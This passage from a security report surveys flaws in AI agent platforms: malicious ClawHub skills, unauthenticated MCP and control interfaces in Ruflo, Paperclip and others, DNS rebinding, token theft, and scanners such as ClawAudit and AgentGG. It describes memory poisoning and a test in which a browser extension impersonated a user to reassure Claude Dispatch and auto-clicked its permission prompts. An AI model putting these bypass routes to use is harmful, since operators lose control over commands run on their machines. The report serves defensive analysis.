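4. The operator followed the instructions and ran the attacker's code.

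OpenClaw's command controls did not apply because the operator, not the agent, ran the program. Requiring approval for every command the agent ran would therefore have added no protection. The paper's abstract describes the attack as running entirely within the model's context, but its detailed account shows that a person took the last step.

The skill package also contained no malware. The Windows program and the Mac command were both on other websites, so a scanner that looked only for harmful code in the package would have found none.

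A signature alone would not have prevented this attack, because a dishonest publisher can sign a skill too. Signatures would help more if the operator could see that the publisher was unknown, or if ClawHub could remove everything signed by an account it had caught publishing malicious skills.

### What ClawHub has changed

The yahoofinance skill was one of many malicious skills. In February 2026, researchers disclosed a campaign they called ClawHavoc, in which attackers filled ClawHub with skills that used fake errors and made-up requirements to trick people into installing password-stealing software. *ASTELD* (2026) attributes this to the marketplace's lenient rules for publishers, who needed only a week-old GitHub account. A single account published 354 of the malicious skills.

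ClawHub responded that month by scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes the process. ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If the skill is new, ClawHub uploads it for automated analysis of what its contents do. It then approves skills judged benign, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily in case a harmless one has changed. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned that the scanning was "not a silver bullet".

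Attackers kept publishing malicious skills. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an account that on May 17 published two skills carrying the ClawHavoc malware, both aimed at users of the trading site TradingView. In June, the EU's cybersecurity service CERT-EU described another deceptive skill, "DeepSeek-Claw", which *SKILLLITE* (2026) counts as a separate attack.

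By the end of May, ClawHub was running three kinds of scanner and using a language model to combine their results into one verdict per skill. Koc and colleagues, two of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation and four for Nvidia, studied those verdicts for 67,453 skills. The system judged 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious. The scanners rarely agreed, and a single scanner accounted for 81.9% of the skills that any of them flagged. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, while SkillSpector, an Nvidia scanner that examines a skill's instructions and declared abilities, flagged only 14.

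This doesn't show that VirusTotal is the better scanner, because its result was one input to the final verdict, and the published data do not include the human checks that had confirmed some skills as malicious. The scanners also look for different things, since VirusTotal mostly recognizes harmful files and SkillSpector warns about risky behavior that may be legitimate. ClawHub's published process includes a step for signing skills, but in May that step was still a proposal.

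Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six such scanners on 1,477 labeled skills (1,147 according to the paper's abstract). The best scanner that marketplaces use missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of benign ones. This false-alarm rate is a serious problem when malicious skills are rare. If 160 skills in a marketplace of 100,000 were malicious, roughly the proportion in one large survey, the scanner would catch about 152 of them but also flag nearly 18,000 harmless skills. Fewer than one warning in a hundred would be for a malicious skill, and operators would probably learn to ignore the warnings. On ClawHub, SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills for which Yang and colleagues collected its results.

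### How many malicious skills?

The security company Koi made the first large count of malicious skills on ClawHub, finding 341 in February. The total soon rose to 824. *ASTELD* credits that figure to the security company Bitdefender, while Koc and colleagues treat it as an update by Koi. Later reports put the total at 1,184. *SKILLLITE* describes the 800 or so malicious skills as roughly 20% of the marketplace, but the scan that found 824 covered 10,700 skills, which makes the share about 8%.

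Studies that confirmed cases by hand found fewer. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 cases in an old copy of ClawHub, but its researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven marketplaces and confirmed 400 of the 620 skills its tool flagged. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed cases in three marketplaces that claimed to have security checks, including ClawHub.

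| Count | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi's first audit | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 |
| Expanded scan | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven marketplaces | 400 |
| Survey cited by Yang and colleagues | 98,380 public skills | 157 |
| ClawHub's own verdicts, May 31 | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 |

These figures do not give a reliable total or trend because the studies overlap, marketplaces remove skills between counts, and attackers upload the same skill many times. One collection that Yang and colleagues used shrank from 703 malicious skills to 193 once they removed duplicates. Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 cases from the large survey and found clear evidence of malicious intent in only 95. Still, hundreds of malicious skills reached public marketplaces, some after scanning began.

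### Installations the user did not begin

An earlier plugin system, which OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in 2023, had a different problem with consent. Many of its plugins needed access to the user's account on another service. They got it through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to another without sharing a password.

In a normal installation, ChatGPT sent the user to the plugin's website to log in and approve the connection. The website issued a one-time code, the user's browser passed it to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT used it to complete the installation.

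In March 2024, the security company Salt Security reported that ChatGPT did not check whether the person completing a plugin installation was the one who had started it. An attacker could start installing a plugin, obtain a code for their own account, and send someone else the link that completed the installation with that code. If that person opened the link while logged in to ChatGPT, the plugin would be installed in their account with the attacker's credentials. Anything ChatGPT then sent to the plugin could reach the attacker.

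OAuth already had a defense against this. The service that starts a login creates a random value, ties it to the user's browser session and requires the same value to come back with the code. A link from a login started in the attacker's browser would then fail in the victim's browser.

Salt Security found two related flaws in the plugins themselves. PluginLab, a service that developers used to build plugins, could issue a login code for a user without confirming that the request came from that user. Through one affected plugin, an attacker could have accessed a victim's private GitHub repositories. Several other plugins did not check where they sent login codes, so an attacker could use a misleading link to obtain a victim's code. OpenAI and the plugin makers fixed the flaws before Salt Security published them, and Salt Security reported no sign that anyone had exploited them.

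By then, OpenAI was already replacing plugins with GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that can connect to outside services. It stopped new plugin conversations on March 19, 2024, and ended the remaining ones on April 9. In October 2025 it introduced ChatGPT apps built on the Model Context Protocol. These apps can also prompt users to link accounts through OAuth, so the login process must still verify who started the connection.

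## What happens when an agent's tool or control interface needs no login?

Besides chat, many agent runtimes have a tool interface, through which other programs call the agent's tools, and a control interface, through which the operator changes the agent's settings. Both usually accept network connections. If either works without a login, anyone who can connect to it can use it.

Anyone who can reach a tool interface that needs no login can run a tool without first getting the model to choose that action. When an instruction arrives through Telegram, the channel adapter checks the sender, the model chooses an action, and only then does the runtime run a tool. A request sent directly to the open interface skips the first two steps, so neither the sender allowlist nor a refusal by the model can block it.

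### Ruflo's open bridge

Ruflo, formerly called Claude Flow, is an open-source platform that coordinates groups of up to 100 agents for coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Its agents reach their tools through a single program, the MCP bridge. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* reports 233 tools on the bridge, including ones for running shell commands, changing databases, managing agents and storing memories.

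Ruflo comes with a configuration file for Docker, which runs programs in partly isolated containers. Before version 3.16.3, the file's default settings made the bridge accept connections from any network the computer was on, and the bridge required no login. The settings opened the platform's database to the network in the same way, so operators who followed the standard installation exposed both the bridge and the database without choosing to.

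Mote points out in *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* that who could connect still depended on firewalls. A home router would usually have blocked outsiders, but on a rented cloud server with no firewall rules, the bridge could have been open to the whole internet.

A stranger could run a command inside the bridge's container with one request to the shell tool. The command ran under the bridge's own account, so the attacker could reach whatever the bridge could, including the operator's keys for AI providers and the stored conversations, without exploiting a second flaw. The attacker could also start new agents at the operator's expense and change the memory that agents use for every user.

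Noma Labs, the security research group that found the flaw, called the bridge "Ruflo's central nervous system". Every tool call and memory operation passed through it, so it needed the combined permissions of all the agents. Connecting everything in one place is convenient for developers, but one missing login then exposes every tool. If the shell, the database and the memory had been separate services with their own credentials, the same mistake would have exposed only one of them.

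MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-59726, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. This is higher than the usual 9.8 for such flaws because the scorers judged that the harm would spread beyond the vulnerable program.

### Stolen keys and altered memory

Noma Labs disclosed the Ruflo flaw on June 30, 2026, and the developers released a fix within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026). The CVE record followed on July 9. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026) still listed no evidence of real attacks on November 21, although exploit code was public by then.

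The developers fixed more than the missing login. By default, the bridge now accepts connections only from its own computer, and an operator who opens it to the network must set up authentication. The shell tool is off by default, the database requires a login, and the container's file system is read-only. The developers also restricted which websites' pages can call the bridge and added tests to keep the old defaults from returning. These protections overlap, so if an operator later opens the bridge with a weak password and an intruder guesses it, the shell tool will still be off by default.

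Updating does not reverse what an intruder has already done. A stolen provider key works from anywhere until the operator cancels it. Altered memory is harder to deal with, because Ruflo's agents save patterns from earlier work and use them in later tasks. Suppose an intruder adds an entry saying that the team always uses a certain package for login pages. Even after the operator installs the update, which closes the bridge, an agent building a login page could find that entry and install the intruder's package.

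Ruflo's advisory warns, "A patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning." It tells operators to close the exposed ports, replace their provider keys, search the agents' memory for planted entries and check the database for tampering. SC Media also reports advice to rebuild the containers from a clean image, although that would not remove planted entries from any memory stored outside them.

A search of the agent's memory may miss a planted instruction. Mote, who writes for the security-testing company Synack, notes that the agent may have summarized the instruction or merged it into other entries, so it may no longer look like an attack. He would prefer to rebuild the system if he could not establish that its memory was sound. Restoring a backup would lose less, but the backup would have to predate the exposure. An installation that used the default settings and was reachable from outside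 was exposed from the first day, so it may have no such backup.

### Other causes of open interfaces

Ruflo's bridge had no login by default. MCP Connect, a program that makes local MCP servers available over a network, had a login, but it was off until the operator set a token. OSV's *GHSA-wvr4-3wq4-gpc5* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, because anyone who could reach the program could run commands on the computer hosting it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28779 · Npm · Mcp-Bridge* recommends that the program refuse to start without a token and reject every request if the token is empty. OpenClaw's developers applied the same fix to unprotected Telegram webhooks.

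The web server management tool nginx-ui had a working login check, but its developers had not applied it to part of the MCP interface. A stranger could therefore use all 12 of its MCP tools, including one that rewrites the web server's configuration. Attackers have exploited this flaw, CVE-2026-33032. Claw Times reports that the fix, released on March 15, 2026, added 27 characters of code.

According to Rapid7, SimpleChat, an application for asking a model about personal and group documents, accepted requests from anyone on several routes for testing, checking and repairing plugins. The code declared that these routes required a login, but that declaration only produced documentation, and the separate code that enforces a login was missing. A developer who read the documentation, or glanced at the code, would have concluded that the routes were protected. An automated test that called each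 route without logging in would have found the flaw, CVE-2026-57206. Its severity score is 8.6, mainly because of the harm an attacker could do to the system's integrity.

The consequences also depend on what the open interface controls. FastGPT, a platform for building agents, let anyone reach its plugin system without authentication. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-26003*, this could crash the plugin system or cause it to lose its record of installed plugins. Either would disrupt an organization that relied on the plugins, but would be far less serious than a stranger running commands.

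Paperclip, a platform that its developers promote for running "zero-human companies", did have a login, but strangers could give themselves a powerful one. Oasis Security published the flaw, CVE-2026-41679, on August 4, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*, describes an attack in four steps:

1. The attacker registers an account. Paperclip does not verify the email address.
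2. The attacker requests a long-lasting key for command-line use and approves the request themselves. Paperclip does not require a second person.
3. The attacker uses the key to import a "company", a bundle that can contain agents. Creating a company directly requires an administrator, but importing one does not.
4. The imported bundle contains an agent set up to start a program on the server. When the attacker wakes the agent, the program runs with the server's privileges.

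Paperclip's agents were designed to start programs, so the platform relied on earlier checks to control who could use that feature. The third step gave a limited login administrator power, but the first two meant that the attacker did not need an existing login. The flaw has a severity score of 10.0. Oasis Security also found several routes with no access checks, which exposed agents' documentation and health information.

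| Product | Why strangers could get in | What they could do | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruflo | The default settings opened the bridge without a login | Run commands, take keys and alter memory | Before 3.16.3 |
| nginx-ui | The developers left the login check off part of the interface | Rewrite the web server's configuration | Before 2.3.4 |
| SimpleChat | The documentation described a login that the code did not enforce | Test and repair plugins | Before 0.241.206 |
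| FastGPT | The plugin interface did not require a login | Crash the plugin system | 4.14.0 to 4.14.5 |
| Paperclip | New users could approve their own keys | Run commands on the server | Before 2026.416.0 |

### Why "only reachable from this computer" is weak protection

A program can listen on the loopback address, which accepts connections only from the same computer. Ruflo now does this by default, a sensible precaution that stops strangers from connecting directly over the internet. But developers create a security problem when they treat it as a substitute for a login.

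AKAOMA's *openclaw CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) describes CVE-2026-25593, a flaw in OpenClaw's gateway before version 2026.1.20 that let any program on the computer connect and rewrite the gateway's configuration without logging in. One setting named a program that the gateway would later look up, and an attacker could use it to make the gateway run a command of their choice. Malware that already ran under the operator's account would gain little from this. The flaw mattered more on a shared computer, or when the malicious program had fewer privileges than the gateway.

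Paperclip's local mode listened only on the loopback address, which only programs on the same computer can reach, and treated every request as coming from an administrator. A web browser is one of those programs, and it constantly runs code from other people's websites. Browsers normally stop a page from communicating freely with other sites, but they identify sites by name, and a site's owner can point its name at any computer, including the user's own.

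The owner of a hostile site can exploit this through DNS rebinding. The visitor's browser loads a page from the attacker's server, which then stops responding. When the browser tries the same domain name again, the name leads to the visitor's own computer. Because the name has not changed, the browser treats Paperclip as part of the attacker's site and lets the page communicate with it. The page could then import and wake a malicious agent on the developer's machine.

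Paperclip 0.3.1 fixed this by checking the site name in each request. A request from the hostile page still carries the attacker's site name, so Paperclip can reject it. The flaw scored 9.6, slightly below the one that let strangers take over a Paperclip server.

Docker's MCP Gateway, which connects agents to MCP servers, had a related flaw that let a malicious website or advertisement manipulate the tools behind the gateway if the operator ran it in one of its network modes (GCVE, 2025). The default mode was unaffected because it does not listen on any network port, so a web page cannot connect to it. Version 0.28.0 fixed the flaw.

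OpenClaw's second flaw, CVE-2026-25253, shows that even a login may not protect a local gateway. Operators manage the gateway through a control page in their browser, which stores their access token. Before version 2026.1.29, a link to that page could specify a gateway address, and the page would connect there and send the token without asking the operator to confirm.

Kasabji, in *The OpenClaw security crisis*, explains how an attacker could use this to take control of the operator's computer. The operator clicks a link that names the attacker's server as the gateway, and the control page sends the token to that server. The attacker's web page, still running in the operator's browser, then connects to the real gateway on that computer. The gateway did not check which website had opened the connection, so it accepted the stolen token. With the operator's access, the attacker could turn off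 the sandbox and run commands.

The operator's browser connected to the gateway for the attacker, so the attack worked even if the gateway accepted no connections from outside. Asking the operator before connecting to a new address would have protected the token. Checking which website had opened the connection would have blocked the attacker's page even after the token was stolen. The flaw scores 8.8, presumably because someone has to open the link first.

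Kasabji reports that many operators use OpenClaw remotely through a reverse proxy or tunnel, and a badly configured one can also undo the protection by making strangers' connections look local, as with the BlueBubbles webhook.

### Claude Dispatch

Dispatch is a feature of Anthropic's Claude Desktop app, which includes an agent that can run commands. According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, Dispatch lets a user message Claude from their phone and have it work on their desktop computer with their local files and apps. The computer has to be awake with the app open.

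In November 2026, Weizman showed in *ThisBash Escape* that a browser extension could also send such orders. He works for Forever Security, which sells protection for employees' computers. Dispatch accepted orders from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the website showed no link to the feature. Any extension allowed to run scripts on claude.ai could therefore give Claude Desktop an order that seemed to come from the user. An attacker could write a malicious extension, compromise an update to a legitimate one, or exploit a flaw in it.

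In Weizman's test, a script sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. Claude did not proceed at first because the package was unfamiliar, so the script sent a reassuring reply posing as the user, and Claude went ahead. The package then opened the computer's Calculator app, a harmless way to prove that code had run outside the browser. The test did not depend on any flaw in the browser.

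Claude asked for permission before acting, but its requests appeared on the web page that the script controlled, and the script clicked "Allow" whenever it found the button. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude may refuse an action if nobody is available to approve it, but here the automatic click was treated as a person's approval. Udinmwen (2026), in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions*, had reported a similar weakness in July, in which a few lines of script could push Anthropic's Chrome extension into tasks involving a user's email and calendar.

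Dispatch connects devices that share a Claude account, so the browser and the agent can be on different computers. If an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop and turns Dispatch on, a malicious extension on their home computer could direct the agent on the laptop, which may hold their employer's source code and passwords. Weizman describes this case but did not demonstrate it, because his test used one computer. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) adds that the researchers have seen personal accounts used with Dispatch on customers' work computers. The researchers reported no real attacks.

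Weizman argues that a signed-in web session proves only that someone logged in earlier, not that the user authorized a particular command on their computer. Any extension with access to the site could have acted in the user's name since then. Browsers limit what extensions can do to the rest of the computer, and Dispatch gave extensions a way around those limits.

A hostile extension that controls a user's claude.ai page can already do serious harm, because it can read their conversations and act through their account. Weizman accepts this, but he argues that permission to interact with a website should not include permission to run commands on a computer. He is right, because running commands can expose every file and password on the machine. Anthropic could separate the two permissions by asking for approval in the desktop app or on a paired phone, where a browser extension cannot press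 the button. This would be somewhat less convenient for users, mostly when they give orders from a browser.

**Anthropic's response.** The researchers reported the flaw on May 14, 2026. By their account in The Hacker News, Anthropic confirmed it five days later but closed their report because it had already found the problem itself. On October 13, according to the researchers, Anthropic told them that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October.

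Dispatch was still available in early November. According to Anthropic's help page, the company had closed it to new users, but existing users "can keep using it for now". The page did not mention a retirement. It also advised people to know how to disconnect Dispatch before turning it on, but did not explain how. The researchers recommend that people who don't need to use Dispatch across devices turn off the cross-device option.

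Retiring Dispatch would not end the dispute over the design, because Weizman says that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions also allow the same attack. He has not published a test of either, so that claim is less well supported than his finding about Dispatch.

### How many systems are exposed?

Security reports often cite counts of 42,665 exposed OpenClaw installations and 492 exposed MCP servers, which measure different things. Both counts appear in *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), which proposes a system for authorizing agents' actions.

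Kasabji attributes the OpenClaw figure to the independent researcher Maor Dayan, who counted the installations that could be identified from the internet. Dayan verified 5,194 of them, about 12%, as vulnerable. An installation can be reachable and still require a login, so the full count does not show how many would have accepted commands from a stranger.

The same study also reported that 93.4% of installations had conditions that let someone bypass authentication, but secondary accounts leave it unclear which installations this covers. Uchibeke applies the percentage to all 42,665, which would be nearly 40,000. Kasabji's wording could mean either all the installations or only those that Dayan verified. The second reading is more plausible, since a researcher could hardly know this about systems he had not checked. It would mean about 4,850 installations.

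The 492 MCP servers are a smaller but more alarming group, because "exposed" here meant having neither authentication nor encryption. Uchibeke credits the count only to "security researchers", but it appears to come from a 2025 scan by the security company Trend Micro. The count does not show how much harm a stranger could have done, because what an MCP server offers can range from weather forecasts to a shell.

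| Systems counted | Source of the count | What "exposed" meant | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 21,000 OpenClaw installations | Censys | Reachable from the internet | January 31, 2026 |
| More than 30,000 OpenClaw installations | Bitsight | Seen on the internet over a longer period | Early 2026 |
| 42,665 OpenClaw installations | Maor Dayan | Reachable, with 5,194 verified as vulnerable | Early 2026 |
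| 492 MCP servers | Probably Trend Micro | Reachable without a login or encryption | 2025 |
| 2,689 nginx-ui installations | Pluto Security | Reachable and running a vulnerable version | Spring 2026 |

The OpenClaw counts differ partly because the number of installations was rising quickly. Censys found about 1,000 on January 25 and more than 21,000 six days later. All three counts date from the weeks when OpenClaw first became popular, before its developers had fixed most of the flaws now on record, so they are poor evidence of how many installations are open to strangers today.

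The newer nginx-ui count comes from The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites a report by CSO Online. This count is more specific than the OpenClaw totals because it includes only vulnerable versions. The site also reports that attackers tried to exploit the flaw on the day it entered the US National Vulnerability Database, two weeks after the fix came out, so operators who waited for the database entry had little or no time to update before the attempts began.

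Kasabji cites data from Terrace Networks, whose decoy systems recorded attackers' automated scans for OpenClaw within hours of a popular online post about the agent on January 26. On some exposed installations that such a scan could find, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly reached Anthropic keys, Telegram and Slack credentials, and complete chat histories.

Of the exposed OpenClaw installations, 98.6% ran on cloud or hosting services instead of home computers. This is partly because internet scans cannot detect an agent on a laptop behind a home router. None of these totals include such agents, which could still have been vulnerable to the flaw that sent the operator's token to another address.

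## How common are these flaws, and can they be found automatically?

Counts of exposed installations measure how many agents strangers can reach, but not how often the agents' code is faulty. The largest attempt to count the faults covers only OpenClaw. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted the 470 advisories that researchers filed against it between January 31 and April 15, 2026.

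They assigned each advisory to the part of the program where the vulnerable operation takes place. For selected advisories, they also compared the code before and after the fix to find the cause of the flaw. An earlier snapshot of 190 advisories, from February, shows how the mix of advisories changed.

| Part of OpenClaw | February | April | Share in February | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
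| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | 35 | 119 | 18.4% | 25.3% |
| Command allowlists and approvals | 46 | 77 | 24.2% | 16.4% |
| Tool execution | 40 | 69 | 21.1% | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 17 | 39 | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Everything else | 5 | 17 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% | 100% |

The gateway, the channel adapters and the plugin system together accounted for 43% of the advisories in February and 57% in April. The gateway had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. But many of these advisories do not involve identity or permissions. The gateway's total, for example, includes flaws that let an attacker run scripts in the operator's browser page.

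The paper bases its account of what caused the flaws on fewer advisories than it counts in its totals. Its close analysis of channel adapters covers only the 35 advisories from February. These consist of the 13 allowlist flaws, the 10 webhook flaws, and 12 flaws in which adapters leaked information or passed injected text to the agent. In one of those 12, the adapter wrote Telegram bot tokens to a log.

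Suwansathit and colleagues attribute all 119 channel advisories to "a single recurring root cause", the use of changeable names. But they found that cause in only 13 of the 35 advisories they analyzed, and the other 84 could have a quite different mix of causes.

### What the counts cannot show

Researchers filed about four OpenClaw advisories a day until mid-February, more than twelve a day for the rest of that month, and about five a day after that. The rate must largely reflect how many people were looking for flaws and how quickly the project handled their reports, because the code can't have become three times worse in late February and then recovered.

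A single company can noticeably change the number of advisories. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding security flaws, says its system found the flaws behind 15 of the first 73 OpenClaw advisories.

The totals also give narrow flaws the same weight as serious ones. GitLab's *GHSA-gw85-xp4q-5gp9* (2026) describes a flaw in an optional Synology Chat plugin that affected only two releases. Duplicates can inflate the totals too. OSV's *GHSA-p44v-rx83-vjp4* is a withdrawn copy of the advisory about Discord display names, so a count that includes withdrawn entries would count that flaw twice.

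Counting only severe flaws would not solve this, because scorers rate the same mistake differently. VulnCheck's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Slack Display Names in allowFrom* scores the Slack naming flaw at 8.6. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw MS Teams &lt; 2026.5.12 Authorization Bypass* scores the same error in the Microsoft Teams adapter at 2.3, assuming that an attack needs special conditions and does limited harm. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62224* (2026) also lists a score of 5.4 for the Teams flaw under an older version of CVSS. A count of high-severity flaws would therefore include the Slack flaw but not the Teams one.

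All 470 advisories come from one project, OpenClaw. Several companies sell agents built on it, so other products may share some of its flaws. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) tested five of these agents, including products from Tencent and Moonshot AI, but it measured how they responded to 205 attack scenarios and did not look for missing checks in the code.

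The security company Apiiro reports that its AI scanner found six flaws in open-source AI tools unrelated to OpenClaw. One was in an API server whose code had authentication turned off, so anyone on the network could list its agents and start their workflows. Such cases show that OpenClaw is not unusual in having these flaws, but they do not show how common the flaws are in agents generally.

### ClawAudit

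Zhang and colleagues tested whether automated static analysis, which examines source code without running it, could find flaws like OpenClaw's. They started with two established tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep looks for patterns in the text and structure of code. CodeQL turns a program into a database that users can query, for example to find which functions call a particular check.

Both tools come with general rules, mostly designed for websites and ordinary server software. The researchers added their own set, called ClawAudit, and evaluated it as follows:

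1. They collected all 602 advisories that OpenClaw had published by May 15, 2026. For 446 of them, they could recover usable source code from just before the fix.
2. They split these by date. The 229 advisories published before April 1 were for writing rules, and the 217 later ones were for testing. They collected the later group only after finishing the rules.
3. They wrote 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL. A typical rule looks for a sensitive operation in a function that contains no matching safety check.
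4. They ran each tool with and without the new rules. A flaw counted as found if the tool flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix it.

The main result is recall, the share of known flaws that a tool finds. These are the figures for the 217 test advisories:

| Tool | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep alone | 47 | 170 | 21.7% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit | 145 | 72 | 66.8% |
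| CodeQL alone | 30 | 187 | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 163 | 54 | 75.1% |

Recall was about the same on the earlier advisories, at 65.5% for Semgrep and 79.0% for CodeQL. If the rules had matched only details specific to the flaws they came from, recall would have been much lower on the later advisories. OpenClaw's developers were evidently still repeating or discovering the same kinds of mistakes.

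However, the fourth step inflates these figures. The tools received only the files that each fix had changed, so a warning about an unrelated line in one of those files counted as a success. Zhang and colleagues did not run the rules on comparable files without a known flaw. Running them on the corrected versions would have helped, because a rule that raised the same warning after the fix had probably not detected the flaw.

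ClawAudit has a category for authentication and authorization flaws, with nine Semgrep rules and four CodeQL rules. The paper gives results by CWE class but doesn't report recall for the category as a whole. CWE is a public classification of software weaknesses, and several of its classes concern identity and permissions. The figures below cover all 446 advisories, including those the researchers used to write the rules.

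| Weakness | Advisories | Semgrep alone | Semgrep with ClawAudit | CodeQL alone | CodeQL with ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect authorization (CWE-863) | 77 | 18 | 45 | 7 | 62 |
| Improper access control (CWE-284) | 21 | 6 | 17 | 2 | 18 |
| Improper authorization (CWE-285) | 18 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
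| Access through a user-supplied resource ID (CWE-639) | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Spoofed identity (CWE-290) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Only the first class is large enough for a useful comparison of the tools. Of its 37 test advisories, Semgrep with ClawAudit found 26 and CodeQL with ClawAudit found 30. CodeQL did better overall partly because developers often put permission checks in separate helper functions, and CodeQL's rules recognize calls to those functions more reliably.

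Some permission flaws are hard for either tool to find because the code contains a check that enforces the wrong policy. OpenClaw's iMessage adapter, for example, checked senders in group chats but accepted people approved only for direct messages. A rule that looks for missing checks would not flag this. Detecting this kind of flaw requires information about who was supposed to have access, which may not be in the code.

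Zhang and colleagues also ran ClawAudit on the whole June 5, 2026 version of OpenClaw. Semgrep produced 3,473 warnings and CodeQL 3,756. The researchers checked 25 from each tool and judged three in each sample to be correct, a precision of 12%. At that rate, a developer would have to read about eight warnings to find a correct one.

Even this figure may be too high. The researchers spread the sample across the different rules, but the rules that produced the most warnings had no correct ones in the sample, so the proportion of correct warnings overall is probably lower. One person did all the checking and counted a warning as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule described, which does not prove that an attacker could exploit it.

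All six correct warnings came from narrow rules. One flags authentication functions that allow access by default, the mistake behind several of OpenClaw's webhook flaws. A project could run a few rules like this on every change and run the broad ones only in occasional audits, when someone has time to review the results.

The study reports no findings in other agents. Zhang and colleagues mention Nanobot and PicoClaw as similar systems but did not run ClawAudit on either. They expect many of the rules to transfer because other agents have similar parts, which is plausible. However, the rules are for JavaScript and TypeScript, so an agent written in another language would need new versions.

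### AgentGG

AgentGG is an open-source scanner that uses language models to read code. Its lead maintainer, Philip Garabandic, used it to find the five naming flaws published in June. Help Net Security's *AgentGG* describes how it works. Each detector is a text file that specifies which files to examine and what to look for. The scanner first surveys the project to select the relevant detectors. A model then traces each suspicious piece of code through the functions that call it, and reports a flaw only if the surrounding code supports the suspicion. An optional second pass rereads the code and labels each finding confirmed, false, outside the scope of the test, or uncertain.

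According to VPNCentral, AgentGG turned OpenClaw's earlier advisories into detectors, each of which looked for one known error elsewhere in the code. One detector flagged the naming error in all five adapters, and the others found nothing.

OpenClaw's developers fixed all five flaws, so this detector's findings were far more reliable than a typical ClawAudit warning. This is probably because the detector looked for one particular mistake that the same developers had already made, while ClawAudit's broad rules flag code that might lack some necessary check. The detector also used a model that could read the surrounding code before reporting a flaw.

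The two tools' results are not directly comparable. Nobody has published AgentGG's recall on a set of known OpenClaw flaws. The other detectors found nothing, which could mean either that the developers had not repeated those mistakes or that the scanner missed them. Garabandic, AgentGG's maintainer, told Help Net Security that it found more bugs than a rival tool, with about 10–20% fewer false positives, but this is his own comparison. He also said that cheap models can find simple flaws such as exposed keys, while complex ones need better models.

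Other AI scanners have found authentication flaws in OpenClaw. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw vulnerabilities exposed by AI-powered code scanner* describes one that traced data from where it enters the program to where it is used, and found a webhook handler that accepted forged requests. The researchers confirmed that the flaws were exploitable.

### Fixing one adapter and not the others

Variant analysis, the search for repeats of a known flaw, doesn't require a specialized product. GitHub's *Community-powered security with AI* includes a simple demonstration that takes a published advisory, finds the source file responsible for the flaw and prompts a model to look for similar bugs in that file.

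Attackers can also use one adapter's fix to find the same mistake in others, because open-source projects publish the corrected code and usually explain what was wrong. The Telegram fix came out in February, but the other five adapters kept the naming error until May, with Teams the last to be fixed, in version 2026.5.12. For nearly three months, anyone could have read the Telegram fix and checked the other adapters. The Teams record lists a second reporter alongside Garabandic, so at least one other person seems to have noticed the problem.

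The empty-allowlist error followed the same pattern. Version 2026.2.22 fixed it for BlueBubbles, but according to GitLab, the Synology Chat plugin had it in that version and the next. The fix corrected a shared function, which evidently did not protect Synology Chat because that plugin decided who had access in its own code.

Developers who find a flaw in one adapter should therefore check all the others before publishing the fix. They could write a detector for the mistake, run it across the project and release the corrections together. Running the detector on every proposed change can also catch the mistake in future adapters. AgentGG can already do this on GitHub, where it examines only the code that a change affects.

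The history of the Matrix adapter shows that such a detector could easily be too narrow. OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026) describes an earlier flaw, fixed in version 2026.2.2, in which the adapter checked the sender's display name against the allowlist. The adapter also accepted a matching account name from any Matrix server, although different people can hold the same name on different servers. AISLE's *CVE-2026-28471* lists the flaw as one of the company's discoveries. Three months later, the adapter needed another fix because it was relying on display names again, this time apparently when building its allowlist at startup.

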